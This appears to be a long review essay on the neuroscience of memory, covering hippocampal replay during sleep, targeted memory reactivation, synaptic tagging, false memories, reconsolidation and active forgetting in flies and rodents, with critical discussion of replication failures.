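The sleeping hippocampus reactivates older memories as well as recent ones. This partly answers the open question of which old memories the brain mixes with new ones, but it also means the two could interfere. In *Sleep microstructure organizes memory replay*, Chang, Tang and colleagues (2025) recorded from many hippocampal neurons at once in mice and tracked the animals' pupils during natural sleep. In NREM sleep, the pupils shrank and widened in a cycle of about a minute. The mice replayed recent experience mostly when their pupils were small, and older memories mostly when their pupils were large. This is more orderly than the random mixing of replays that theorists had proposed.

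The team then tested whether the difference mattered for memory. Mice learned which of several holes in a board hid a sugar reward, then slept for two hours. They could not find the reward afterwards if the experimenters disrupted ripples only while their pupils were small, but they remembered normally if the disruption occurred only while their pupils were large. In another experiment, mice spent several days learning one location and then learned a new one. Disrupting ripples during the small-pupil periods impaired memory for the new location but not the familiar one.

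Separation in time could limit interference because neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. If the neurons for both locations fired in the same burst, the brain might join the two memories, and a later cue could retrieve a mixture. This is much less likely if the bursts are many seconds apart. The hippocampus also seems to differ between the two periods. It receives stronger excitatory input from outside when the pupils are small, which might suit storing new material, and has more local inhibition when the pupils are large.

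This arrangement would still provide the mixed training that McClelland and colleagues called for. Switching between old and new memories every minute or so throughout a night of sleep could work like alternating between items A and B in the two-weight example.

The experiment does not show that the separation prevents interference. To show that, researchers would have to make old and new memories replay together and see whether the mice confused them. The theory also does not easily explain why disrupting ripples during large-pupil periods, when older memories replay, did no measurable harm. Older memories may suffer only after many disrupted nights, or they may not need this replay.

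### Evidence from sleeping people

Researchers can rarely record ripples in people, because scalp electrodes do not reliably pick up such small, deep signals. Most recordings come from patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors have implanted electrodes to locate the source of the seizures. In such patients, *Sleep spindles mediate hippocampal-neocortical coupling during long-duration ripples* found that activity in the hippocampus and neocortex became linked mainly during longer ripples. But the patients had learned nothing in particular before sleeping, and the paper acknowledges that a connection with memory is an assumption.

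Schreiner and colleagues added a learning task, in which 25 healthy people and ten patients turned their heads towards one of four screens to look at pictures of objects. Each screen had its own sound. Participants later had to recall which way they had been facing when they saw each picture. The researchers trained a program to distinguish left from right in the brain activity of people recalling a picture, then played some of the sounds during NREM sleep. About a second after a sound, the program could identify from the sleeping person's brain activity, better than chance, whether that sound belonged to the left or the right. In the patients, the program's success correlated with ripples that coincided with spindles. Schreiner and colleagues present this as the first evidence in people that ripples play a part in reactivation. The finding fits the rodent work, but it is only a correlation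 because nobody altered the patients' ripples.

Playing the sounds also made memory worse. Among the healthy participants, recall of pictures whose sound had played during the night fell from 57 to 50 per cent, while recall of the others fell from 59 to 55 per cent. Among the patients, recall fell by 16 percentage points for pictures whose sound had played and by 9 for the others. One possible reason is that the healthy participants had only four sounds for 168 pictures, so each sound was linked to about 42 pictures, and the memories of those pictures may have competed. Reactivating a memory in sleep evidently does not always strengthen it.

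This was unexpected, because the method, called targeted memory reactivation, normally aims to improve memory. Rasch and colleagues had people learn a set of images while smelling an odour, and those who smelled it again in slow-wave sleep recalled more. Rudoy and colleagues paired each image and its location with a sound, and people forgot less about the locations whose sounds played while they slept. In a meta-analysis of 91 experiments with 2,004 participants, the average benefit was 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.38). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with cueing would do better than about 61 per cent of people without it. The effect is modest, but because the cues concern particular memories, it is better evidence for reactivation than a general benefit from sleep would be.

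The true effect may be smaller, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Ball, Kimel and Keller (2025), in *No Evidence for a Targeted Memory Reactivation Effect on Word-Meaning Priming*, report that cues during sleep did not help people retain a recently encountered meaning of an ambiguous word. In a review of sound stimulation, Sabaghypour, Farkhondeh Tale Navi and Batterink (2025), in *Echoes of Pink Noise*, mention several other null results and some cases of increased forgetting. They suggest that success may depend on the cue, the stage of sleep and the strength of the memory. This is plausible, but with so many possible conditions, almost any result can be explained afterwards. Beitner and Feld (2026), in *Reactivating memory, replicating science*, still describe the size and robustness of the effect as uncertain. They are working on ManyBeds, a replication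 across many laboratories that should give a better answer than more small experiments.

In a related method, experimenters play bursts of noise in time with slow oscillations to strengthen the rhythm itself, rather than playing sounds that people have learned. Early studies found that people then remembered word pairs much better the next morning. But a meta-analysis covering 206 people found that the estimated benefit fell steadily with the year of publication, from 0.99 standard deviations in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021, when the noise appeared to do harm. No other feature of the studies explained the decline. About a third of the participants may also have noticed whether they were getting the noise. Early results in this field can therefore be badly misleading, though the decline does not by itself count against cueing, which is a different technique.

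Researchers also disagree about why sleep helps memory. Yonelinas and colleagues suggest that people simply take in less competing material while asleep. According to *Memory evolution during sleep* (2025), new findings count against the idea that this is the only benefit. Dolan (2025) reports one such finding in *Scientists shed new light on the mysterious memory-altering power of sleep*. People who slept soon after a one-off event remembered the order of what happened better, even 15 months later, but sleep did not preserve the perceptual details in the same way. If sleep only kept out competing material, we would expect it to protect the details too.

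### Replay without ripples, the hippocampus or sleep

Most studies look for replay only during ripples or bursts of firing, so they miss any that occurs at other times. Widloski and Foster searched without this restriction in recordings from three rats that were looking for chocolate in an arena with movable barriers. They found 6,580 replays, in which the place cells of a stationary rat traced a smooth path. About 20 per cent contained neither a ripple nor a burst. In the others, ripples occurred when the replayed path passed through certain parts of the arena, wherever the rat was. Widloski and Foster propose that a ripple marks a replay for broadcast to the rest of the brain, which would make ripples part of how the brain selects what to keep. The rats were awake, so the proportion in sleep may differ. But if replays without ripples also occur in sleep, experiments that disrupt ripples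 leave them intact and may underestimate what replay does.

Replay does not always need the hippocampus either. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) taught mice to poke their noses into five holes in a fixed order. This skill depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a region beneath the cortex that is important for learned movements. Neurons there fired in characteristic sequences during the task and repeated them in sleep, often faster and mostly in the original order. The content of the replay predicted how much a mouse would improve. Replay continued unchanged in mice that had lost the whole hippocampus on both sides.

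In a separate test, the experimenters injected the striatum after training with a drug that blocks changes in synapses. Mice in the early stages of learning did much worse the next day, by 1.78 standard deviations, and on average fell back to their level of the day before. This shows that the striatum needs some offline process, but not which one, because the drug did not target replay. The results fit the case of H.M., who could still learn skills. Thompson and colleagues conclude that different memory systems can replay experience independently. This is compatible with the standard account if that account covers only memories that depend on the hippocampus from the start.

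Some offline processing happens mainly during waking rest. Zaki, Pennington and colleagues (2024), in *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days*, let mice explore a harmless box and two days later gave them shocks in a different one. After a strong shock, but not a weak one, the mice froze more in the harmless box than in a box they had never seen. In the hours after the strong shock, hippocampal neurons from both experiences became active together, more often while the mice were awake than while they slept. When the experimenters disrupted hippocampal activity during this period, the mice still feared the box where they had been shocked, but the fear did not spread to the harmless one. This indirectly supports the idea that separate replay prevents interference, since the mice came to link two memories that were active together.

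The link between small pupils and the replay of recent experience may not be limited to sleep. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) measured magnetic fields from the brains of 25 people who alternated between practising a sequence of movements and taking short breaks. Replay was more common when their pupils were small, as in the sleeping mice, and people with more replay made larger gains across the breaks in early learning.

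### What is well supported and what is disputed

The best-supported claim is that, in rats and mice, activity during hippocampal ripples in the hours after learning helps preserve new memories of places. Several laboratories have found that disrupting this activity impairs these memories, and boosting it in sleeping mice improved later memory. There is also good evidence that ripples, spindles and slow oscillations tend to coincide in both rodents and people. It is less certain that this coincidence lets the neocortex learn.

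Most of these experiments tested whether an animal could find a reward again. Better memory for one location is not evidence for the larger claim of complementary learning systems theory, that replay builds general knowledge in the neocortex. In people, cueing probably improves memory slightly, but it can also impair it under conditions that nobody can yet predict. It is also unclear what sleep adds to quiet rest. Brodt, Inostroza and colleagues (2023), in *Sleep*, accept that sleep supports long-term consolidation but say that researchers do not know how this differs from consolidation in waking. Part of the difference may have little to do with replay, since sleep also seems to weaken many synapses.

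## How does a brain choose what to keep, and does it check whether it is true?

People forget most of what happens to them, so the brain must favour some events over others when forming lasting memories. This selection happens in several stages. A new memory can lapse within hours, be replayed little that night, or fade over the following weeks, and even an old memory can change when something brings it to mind. The main influences experimenters have found to help a memory last are novelty, reward and repetition. Far fewer experiments address whether any stage also favours accurate memories over false ones.

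### A mark that lapses

The earliest stage takes place in single synapses. Weak electrical stimulation of a pathway in the hippocampus strengthens its synapses for only about three to six hours, according to *The neuroscience of positive memory deficits in depression*. Strong stimulation can strengthen them for weeks or months, which requires new proteins. *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture* adds that stronger stimulation makes the change at each synapse last longer but does not make it larger. How long a change lasts is therefore partly independent of its size.

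A neuron makes most of these proteins in its cell body, far from its thousands of synapses, and only some of those synapses should receive them. According to the synaptic tagging and capture hypothesis, stimulation leaves a temporary tag on the synapses it activates. The proteins may spread widely through the cell, but only tagged synapses capture them. If the tag decays before any proteins arrive, the synapse returns to its earlier strength.

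Frey and Morris tested this idea in 1997 on slices of rat hippocampus, using two separate inputs to the same neurons. Stimulating one input weakly strengthened its synapses only temporarily, but the strengthening lasted if they had already stimulated the other input strongly. In another version, they stimulated an input strongly while a drug stopped the cells from making proteins. The strengthening should have faded, but it lasted if they had strongly stimulated the other input beforehand, presumably because the synapses captured proteins the neurons had already made. The tag decayed in less than three hours. *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP* explains that the cell may make the proteins either before or after the synapse acquires its tag.

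The hypothesis implies that a trivial event may be remembered because something unrelated happened around the same time. Researchers have found this in animals and call it behavioural tagging. *Evidence of Maintenance Tagging in the Hippocampus* describes how weak training, which would normally leave only a short-term memory, can produce one that lasts at least 24 hours if the animal also has a novel experience within a limited period. A similar effect occurred in schoolchildren who had learned about a story or a drawing. This could be a useful rule of thumb, because events shortly before or after a major one may be connected with it, but it would preserve coincidental details just as well as relevant ones.

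### Waking ripples and the night's replay

Replay gives the brain another chance to choose what to keep. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023) recorded from hundreds of hippocampal neurons in mice that alternated left and right turns in a figure-of-eight maze for water (*Selection of experience for memory by hippocampal sharp wave ripples*, later published in *Science*). The pattern of firing drifted steadily over the session, so the researchers could use it to estimate which lap a mouse was on, to within a block of five.

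Most waking ripples occurred in the part of the maze where the mice drank. About a third contained recognisable replay, usually of the current lap. While awake, the mice replayed some laps many times and others only a few times, and when they slept afterwards, they replayed mostly the laps they had already replayed. Across 16 sessions with five mice, the correlation between waking and sleeping replay was 0.86. Replay during sleep before the maze showed no such correlation.

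Yang and colleagues propose that waking ripples tag experiences for later consolidation. They use "tag" loosely, as the experiment did not look for the chemical marks that Frey and Morris inferred. The experiment was also observational, so neurons that happened to become more excitable on certain laps might fire more in both waking ripples and sleep, without the ripples causing the sleep replay. A stronger test would be to lengthen ripples on laps that the experimenter picks and see whether the mouse replays those laps more in its sleep.

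The mice ran every lap in the same maze for the same kind of reward, so neither novelty nor reward explains why a mouse replayed one lap more than another. Perhaps the mouse settled into the right state while drinking on only some laps. If so, selection at this fine scale is partly due to chance.

When experiences differ more, novelty and duration do matter. In *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor, 2023), rats ran on two straight tracks that differed in familiarity or in the number of laps. During sleep, the rats replayed a track more if they had run more laps on it, but less if they already knew it well. As in the mice, the total number of waking replays predicted which track the rats would replay in their sleep. This makes sense if replay is for material that the neocortex has yet to learn, because a long new experience contains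 more of it than a familiar one.

Ramadan, Eschenko and Sara (2009), in *Hippocampal Sharp Wave/Ripples during Sleep for Consolidation of Associative Memory*, compared rats that had to learn which three places in a maze held food with rats that received food at random while exploring. Ripples became more frequent in slow-wave sleep after early sessions in both groups. They increased further in the rats that had to learn where the food was, and this further increase correlated with later improvement at the task. Novelty and food may be enough to make ripples more frequent, but a dependable link between a place and a reward appears to increase them more. This is some evidence, though only correlational, that the brain selects memories by usefulness.

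### Genes that extend a memory

Many memories survive the first few nights but disappear within a month. In 2025, Priya Rajasethupathy's laboratory published a study in *Nature* of what separates these from the memories that last. The Transmitter's *To persist, memories surf molecular waves from thalamus to cortex* describes how thirsty mice moved through a virtual corridor with two places to drink, one of which they encountered more often. After a week of training, they had learned both places and licked in anticipation at each. Between 15 and 30 days later, they remembered only the frequent one. When the experimenters used light to disrupt the pathway from the thalamus to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain, the mice did not consolidate the memory.

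The team then tracked which genes the neurons in these regions used over the weeks, and disabled some of those genes with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Three genes turned out to be important, each making a protein that regulates many other genes. Rockefeller University's *How the brain decides what to remember* describes what the laboratory thinks each one contributes.

| Gene | Region | Proposed contribution | When recall suffered without it |
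|---|---|---|---|
| *Camta1* | Thalamus | Keeps the memory going at first | Days to weeks after training |
| *Tcf4* | Thalamus | Helps cells stick together and supports their structure | Days to weeks after training |
| *Ash1l* | Anterior cingulate cortex | Alters how the cell packages its DNA, which makes the memory more persistent | Weeks to months after training |

The mice could form the memory without any of these genes, but could not keep it. Rajasethupathy compares the genes to a series of timers. The early ones start quickly and soon run out, while the later ones are slower but last longer. A memory fades if it never reaches the later timers. This differs from older models in which a single molecular switch made a memory permanent. Related work has found durable changes to DNA packaging in cortical neurons that belong to a memory trace (*Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional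 responses via durable chromatin remodeling*).

The experiment is good evidence that lasting memories need continuing work in several brain regions, but weaker evidence that the brain selects what is important. The researchers used repetition as a stand-in for importance, but a mouse that visits one place more often also gets more practice at remembering it, and almost any theory predicts that a better-practised memory will last longer. The researchers do not yet know what starts the timers or sets their length.

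An earlier study by the same laboratory suggests that a memory's content need not matter much to whether the brain keeps it. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* summarises the study as finding that inhibiting part of the thalamus in mice disrupted consolidation, while boosting its activity saved memories that would otherwise not have consolidated. The boost did this without changing anything about what the mice had experienced.

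### False memories after sleep

A memory can be wrong because it doesn't match the experience, as when someone recalls a word that was not on a list. It can also be wrong because the experience itself was misleading, as when someone accurately remembers a lie. Researchers who study false memory and sleep have mostly examined the first kind of error, because it is easy to produce in a laboratory.

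Their usual method is the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. People see or hear a list of related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "sick", that omits an obvious one, "doctor". Many later remember the missing word, which psychologists call the lure. Theories make opposite predictions about sleep's effect. If sleep strengthens what related memories have in common, people should recall more lures after it. If sleep preserves the details of the words on the list, those details should help people reject the lures.

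Experiments on sleep and false memory have had mixed results. Newbury and Monaghan (2018), in *When does sleep affect veridical and false memory consolidation?*, combined 13 experiments with 596 participants and found that sleep had no reliable overall effect on either true or false memories. For lures, the related words that were not on the studied lists, the average difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.54. The results varied more than chance would explain. List length accounted for much of the variation, and false memories tended to increase after sleep when the lists were short. One explanation is that a long list brings the lure to mind so strongly during learning that sleep can add little.

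In *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023) tested this with 488 people and set their main analyses before collecting any data. Participants studied 20 lists of eight words. Twelve hours later, two groups wrote down what they could remember, one after a night's sleep and the other after a day awake.

| Average number of words recalled after 12 hours | Sleep | Awake |
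|---|---|---|
| Words from the lists (out of 160) | 17.3 | 13.4 |
| Lures (out of 20) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Other words not on the lists | 6.8 | 10.1 |

The two groups recalled almost the same number of lures. The difference was statistically significant only after Mak and colleagues adjusted for how many other wrong words each person had written, and then only barely (p = 0.045). A Bayesian analysis strongly favoured no effect on lures. However, that method is known to lean towards finding no effect, and here it also gave evidence against a benefit of sleep for the studied words, even though that benefit is much better established.

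Of the results, the drop in other wrong words looks most like error correction. Part of it came from the time of day, because even with no delay, people tested in the evening wrote more of these words than people tested in the morning (5.6 against 4.7). But the gap was larger after 12 hours, so sleep probably contributed. Sleep may have helped people judge, during recall, whether a word had come from the lists, which would not be evidence that the sleeping brain had removed false items. Sleep also did not reduce the lures, the wrong words that fitted the lists best.

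A smaller experiment, *Sleep and False Memory Production* (Conte, Malloggi and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the form of the test matters. After sleep, 18 people who had to recall the words unprompted produced more lures from lists on which they had not already been tested. Another 20 people, who only had to say whether a given word was old or new, showed no such increase. Neither result is secure, because the groups were so small. Overall, it is uncertain whether sleep creates false memories of this kind, but there is little sign that it reliably removes them.

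### A place preference created during sleep

De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells*, tested more directly what a sleeping brain will store. They implanted electrodes in the hippocampus of mice and in a bundle of fibres where stimulation is rewarding. They let each mouse explore an arena and identified one place cell and the spot where it fired. Then the mouse slept for an hour. Each time a computer detected that cell firing, it triggered the rewarding stimulation two milliseconds later. Each mouse received an average of 567 stimulations, nearly all during slow-wave sleep, and over a third coincided with ripples.

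On waking, the mice went straight to the spot the cell represented and spent four to five times as long there as before, though they had never been rewarded there. The sleeping brain had linked the place to a reward because the two signals arrived together, and apparently no check against what had happened there stopped it.

The main sleep experiment used only five mice, and the researchers neither assigned mice to conditions at random nor analysed the results blind. Two other mice, for which the stimulation was not rewarding, served as a useful control and showed no preference afterwards. Across all seven, the mice that liked the stimulation more when awake also learned more from it in their sleep. The mice may not have had a false memory in the ordinary sense, since they might prefer a place without remembering any event there. People can form new associations in sleep too. *Enhance, delete,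 incept* describes volunteers who smelled pleasant and unpleasant odours paired with different tones during NREM sleep, and who later sniffed more deeply when they heard the tones that had been paired with pleasant odours.

The mice's preference was already weakening by their third and fourth minutes in the arena, which fits how animals normally stop visiting a place that no longer rewards them. So the false association was tested, but only after the mice had stored it and acted on it.

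### When recall reopens a memory

In 2000 Nader, Schafe and LeDoux reported that recall could make a settled memory fragile again, although consolidation had long been thought to happen only once. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again and then injected a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a region important for fear. Four hours later the rats were still afraid of the tone, but the next day they froze much less. The drug did not have this effect on rats that had not heard the reminder, or when the injection came six hours after it. It also reduced freezing when the memory was two weeks old. The researchers concluded that a recalled memory has to be stabilised again, a process called reconsolidation.

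Supporting cells called astrocytes seem to take part. *Beyond neurons* describes experiments in which silencing the astrocytes that became active during recall kept mice from restabilising a fear memory. Some of these cells respond to noradrenaline, a chemical that the brain releases in arousing situations. Making astrocytes more sensitive to it caused mice with a weak fear memory to behave as if it were a strong one, but it also made the memory less precise, so the mice were afraid even in places they had never been.

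Recall reopens a memory only under certain circumstances, which researchers call boundary conditions. In 2004 Suzuki and colleagues found that a fear memory reopened only if mice spent long enough back in the chamber where they had received shocks, and that older or stronger memories needed a longer visit. If the visit was very long, the mice began to learn that the chamber was safe. The drug that weakened the fear after shorter visits then blocked this new learning and left the fear in place. Surprise also seems to matter. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt reported in 2013 that propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of noradrenaline, weakened a learned fear in people only when the reminder differed from what they expected.

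This last condition makes biological sense, because a memory needs revising mainly when it has just led to a wrong prediction. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* describes a possible link with replay. As animals updated an old memory after a change in reward, the content of their replay changed, but the rate of ripples during waking rest did not.

Early human studies raised hopes of treating phobias and trauma by reopening a fear memory and then weakening it, but later studies have failed to reproduce many of their results. In 2009 Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet reported that propranolol taken before a reminder removed a learned fear response. Some later attempts to repeat this failed, including one in Kindt's own laboratory. In 2010 Schiller and colleagues reported that teaching people shortly after a reminder that a signal was safe stopped the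 fear from returning, without any drug. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers found no lasting effect in a large preregistered replication in 2020, and when they reanalysed the original data, the result depended on which participants had been excluded. In seven experiments published in 2016, Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks also failed to reproduce an influential finding about motor skills, that practising a new sequence of finger movements after a reminder damages memory of the old one.

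Some experiments may have failed because they did not meet the boundary conditions for reconsolidation. But nobody can tell in advance whether a reminder has reopened a person's memory, so almost any negative result could be explained this way. Reconsolidation is well supported in animals under some conditions, but it is an uncertain basis for deliberately changing a person's memory.

### Importance without verification

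It is reasonable to think that brains select memories by importance, as long as "importance" means novelty, reward, arousal and repetition. A brain can register these signals at the time, and they would often pick out what an animal will need. Direct evidence that brains keep the most useful memories is scarcer, because few experiments have tested whether the memories that survive are the ones that help most later. Sun and colleagues propose predictability as the criterion, which would be closer to a test of accuracy but could still let in false information that is consistent.

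No experiment described here shows the brain checking a memory against independent evidence and blocking its consolidation if it is false. Most of the experiments could not have shown this, because they gave the animal nothing false to reject. A mouse that finds water in a corridor, for example, has a true memory of where the water was. The exception is the sleep experiment with place cells, in which the brain kept a false association. Brains may still have a check that stops other kinds of error.

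Brains do correct memories, but this seems to depend on new experience. A mouse visits a remembered place and finds no reward, or a person's expectation fails and the memory becomes open to revision. Revision may not improve the memory, because the new information may be false. Storing first and correcting later is probably good enough for an animal that learns mostly from what it sees and touches, if it can survive its mistakes. People also learn a great deal from what others tell them, much of which they will never test, and an AI agent that works from emails and web pages depends on such reports even more.

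## What does forgetting achieve, and is a forgotten memory gone?

A brain can revise an outdated memory, but many memories stop affecting behaviour altogether. Experiments on flies and rodents, most of them since 2010, suggest that brains have mechanisms that promote forgetting, and that some memories an animal seems to have lost are still partly there.

### Why a memory fails

Suppose a woman can't remember where she parked this morning. The memory trace may have weakened with time (decay), or it may survive but lack a cue to activate it (failed retrieval), in which case she may remember when she walks into the car park. Other memories, such as the spaces she used earlier in the week, may compete with it (interference). A process in her brain may also have weakened the trace or blocked access to it (active forgetting). These explanations overlap. Decay might be passive wear or the result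 of an active process, and interference can block retrieval without damaging the trace.

One experiment shows how hard it is to separate interference from active suppression. People learn a list of sports, then practise recalling only some of them, and afterwards they are worse at recalling the others. Berry, Guhle and Davis (2024), in *Active forgetting and neuropsychiatric diseases*, describe evidence that the prefrontal cortex suppresses the competing items, although the effect looks like plain interference. In rats, a drug that blocked one type of receptor there for dopamine, a chemical messenger, eliminated this kind of forgetting.

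### A forgetting signal in fruit flies

The most detailed evidence for active forgetting comes from fruit flies, which learn to avoid an odour that comes with an electric shock. They store this memory in a brain structure called the mushroom body, where the shock makes certain neurons release dopamine. The dopamine weakens synapses between the neurons that respond to the odour and some of the neurons that steer the fly's behaviour.

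Berry, Cervantes-Sandoval and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Is Required for Learning and Forgetting in Drosophila*, found that the dopamine neurons stay active after training and gradually weaken the memory. They gave flies heat-sensitive proteins so that warming them to 32°C blocked the output of these neurons in one group and made the neurons fire in another. Blocking the output for 40 minutes or more after training improved memory at three hours. Twenty minutes of extra firing at any time after training abolished the memory.

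Berry and colleagues concluded that dopamine was causing forgetting rather than hindering consolidation. Part of a fly's memory normally consolidates within an hour, but changing the dopamine neurons' activity after that had just as much effect. The extra memory was gone by 16 hours, whereas consolidated memory should have lasted. Chilling the flies, which destroys only unconsolidated memory, also erased the extra memory.

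The same neurons can serve both learning and forgetting because dopamine acts on two receptors. Flies need the dDA1 receptor to learn, while flies that lack the DAMB receptor learn more or less normally but forget slowly. DAMB acts partly through Rac1, a protein that reshapes the internal scaffolding of synapses. *Forgetting is regulated through Rac activity in Drosophila* (2010) reports that inhibiting Rac extended early memory from a few hours to more than a day. Inhibiting Rac also stopped new learning from interfering with the old, so decay and interference may share a mechanism, at least in flies.

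Rac1 affects forgetting in mice too, though less consistently. According to *Time-dependent inhibition of Rac1 in the VTA enhances long-term aversive memory*, blocking Rac1 in the hippocampus extended a memory for objects from one or two days to five. The same experimenters found no effect on fear of a place, but a study of rats did.

### New neurons in the hippocampus

The dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, keeps producing neurons after birth, rapidly in infant mice and more slowly in adults. The new cells compete with existing ones for connections. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy* (Akers et al., 2014) tested whether this competition disturbs memories the circuit already holds.

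Researchers used shocks to teach mice to fear a chamber. Adults still froze there 28 days later. Mice trained at 17 days old froze the next day but had largely forgotten within a week. The researchers then gave trained adults a running wheel, because running increases the production of new neurons. Six weeks later, the runners froze less than mice without a wheel. Neither a locked wheel nor running before the training reduced freezing.

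Running changes much in the body besides the production of new neurons, so Akers and colleagues also used mice in which a drug kills the dividing cells that become new neurons. When these mice received the drug, they could run without forgetting. In ordinary adult mice, two drugs that increase neuron production caused forgetting without running. Slowing neuron production in infant mice helped them remember.

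Guinea pigs and degus, another rodent, provided a further test because they produce most of these neurons before birth. Their infants remembered for four weeks, but forgot if the experimenters increased neuron production after training. The case that new neurons can cause forgetting is strong because so many different methods support it. *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat* (Scott, Terstege and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to rats.

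The rewiring seems to cause the forgetting, rather than the number of new neurons. *Engram neurons* describes work in which limiting new neurons' connections prevented forgetting, while increasing those connections caused more forgetting even without extra neurons. After rewiring, a familiar cue may no longer trigger the original pattern of activity.

It is less clear that the purpose of new neurons is to cause forgetting. They also help animals learn, so lost memories may be a side effect. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons* also reports that new neurons affect recent fear memories but not older ones, and that mice with few new neurons have more interference between memories.

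### Weaker synapses after sleep

In their synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli propose that learning during the day mostly strengthens synapses, and that sleep scales down the brain's synapses as a whole. Stronger synapses need more energy, and if strengthening continued, they would approach their maximum and have little room to record anything new. Sleep is a good time to scale them down because the sleeping brain can reactivate a wide range of memories, not only those its current surroundings bring up.

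De Vivo, Bellesi and colleagues (2017), in *Ultrastructural evidence for synaptic scaling across the wake/sleep cycle*, tested this with an electron microscope. They compared three groups of four mice. One group had slept for most of the previous seven hours, another had stayed awake at night of their own accord, and the experimenters had kept the third awake during the day with new objects. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on the receiving neuron, and stronger synapses have a larger area of contact. Annotators outlined the spines without knowing which group each sample came from, and the final analysis covered 6,920 synapses.

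The contact area at synapses was on average 18.9 per cent smaller after sleep than after natural waking, and 17.5 per cent smaller than after enforced waking. The two waking groups hardly differed, so time of day and stress are unlikely explanations. Small and medium-sized synapses shrank, but the largest fifth did not.

Because of this selectivity, scaling could make strong memories clearer while weak ones fade. Suppose a memory depends on synapses of strength 1.5 among others of strength 1. If all of them shrink by 18 per cent, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the memory stands out as much as before. If only the weaker ones shrink by that amount, the ratio rises to about 1.8.

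De Vivo and colleagues did not test any memories, and they measured each mouse only once, so they could not track individual synapses over time. An average decrease can hide increases, and they accept that a few synapses may grow during sleep. There is evidence that some do. In 2014, Guang Yang, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues reported that after mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, sleep promoted the growth of new spines on particular branches of neurons in the motor cortex. Bellesi and De Vivo (2020) call the direction of change in sleep controversial, because different laboratories have found both strengthening and weakening. The findings are compatible if sleep strengthens a few synapses involved in recent learning and weakens many others. Replay theories require some synapses to strengthen during sleep.

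### How forgetting could improve decisions

Blake Richards and Paul Frankland, who both worked on the experiments with new neurons, made a general case for forgetting in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (2017). They argue that memory exists to guide decisions, not to keep information for as long as possible. Forgetting can help in a changing world by reducing the influence of outdated information, and in a noisy one by removing details of single events that would otherwise distort general conclusions.

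They compare the second benefit with regularisation, the name engineers give to methods that discourage a model from fitting noise. One common method, weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce. In effect, every weight shrinks slightly at each step. The earlier example of a student with two weights shows the result. The true rule was (1, 0), but a misleading record of item B led the fully trained student to (1, −0.75). Suppose training instead minimises

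(1 − w₁)² + (0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂)² + 0.4(w₁² + w₂²).

The first two terms are the squared errors on A and B, and the last is the penalty. The student now settles at (0.65, −0.30). Its squared distance from the true weights falls from 0.56 to 0.21, so on average it predicts new cases better. But its memory is worse, because it gives 0.65 for item A when the recorded value is 1. If the penalty is 10 instead of 0.4, the distance rises to 0.83, which is worse than with no penalty.

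The comparison is useful, but it does not show that brains must forget details to generalise. In the model by Sun and colleagues, a brain with two stores can generalise well and still remember the details. Forgetting is also a crude way to remove outdated information, since a fact that has gone unused for years may still be true and important.

There is better evidence for flexibility. Berry, Guhle and Davis describe mice lacking the protein synaptotagmin-3 that failed to forget what they had learned in a water maze when they had to learn something new there. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) tested whether an animal forgets faster when a memory stops being relevant. Mice like to explore new things, so a mouse that spends more time with a new object than with an old one evidently remembers the old one. Their mice normally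 remembered an object for a week but not for two. Mice that repeatedly revisited the box where they had met the object, while it was empty, showed no preference after only a week. They kept the preference if the experimenters silenced the neurons of the memory trace during those visits.

O'Leary and colleagues explain this as a form of learning. In their model, the strength V of the link between object and box changes by α(x − V) at each step, where x is 1 if the object is there and 0 if it isn't. For mice in ordinary cages, the best estimate of the learning rate α when the object was absent was 0.07. At that rate, the link keeps 93 per cent of its strength after one step without the object and about 48 per cent after ten. For mice that had received a Rac1 inhibitor, the estimate was 0.01, so the link keeps about 90 per cent of its strength after ten steps.

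The model fits the data better than random forgetting rates do, but that is an easy test. Mice that had revisited the empty box also explored both objects more than other mice did, so instead of forgetting the old object, they may have remembered it and found its return surprising.

### Memories that light brings back

Researchers can test whether a forgotten memory still exists by trying to activate its trace directly. They alter a mouse so that its active neurons make a light-sensitive protein unless its food contains a particular drug. They withdraw the drug around the time of training, which labels the neurons active then. Later, light from an implanted fibre makes the same neurons fire.

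O'Leary and colleagues did this in the dentate gyrus two weeks after mice had encountered an object, when they would normally have forgotten it. After three minutes of light just before the test, the mice again preferred the new object. The difference from mice without light was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). A strong enough natural cue also worked. Five minutes with the original objects an hour before the test restored the memory, though mice that had not encountered the objects before formed no lasting memory from the same exposure.

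Memories from infancy can return in the same way. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice received shocks in one box at 17 days old and entered a different box as adults. There, they froze only while light activated the neurons labelled in infancy. Mice that had been in the first box without shocks did not freeze when the light was on, so the light alone did not explain the freezing. The rapid forgetting of infancy, which Akers and colleagues linked to new neurons, therefore seems to be at least partly a loss of access.

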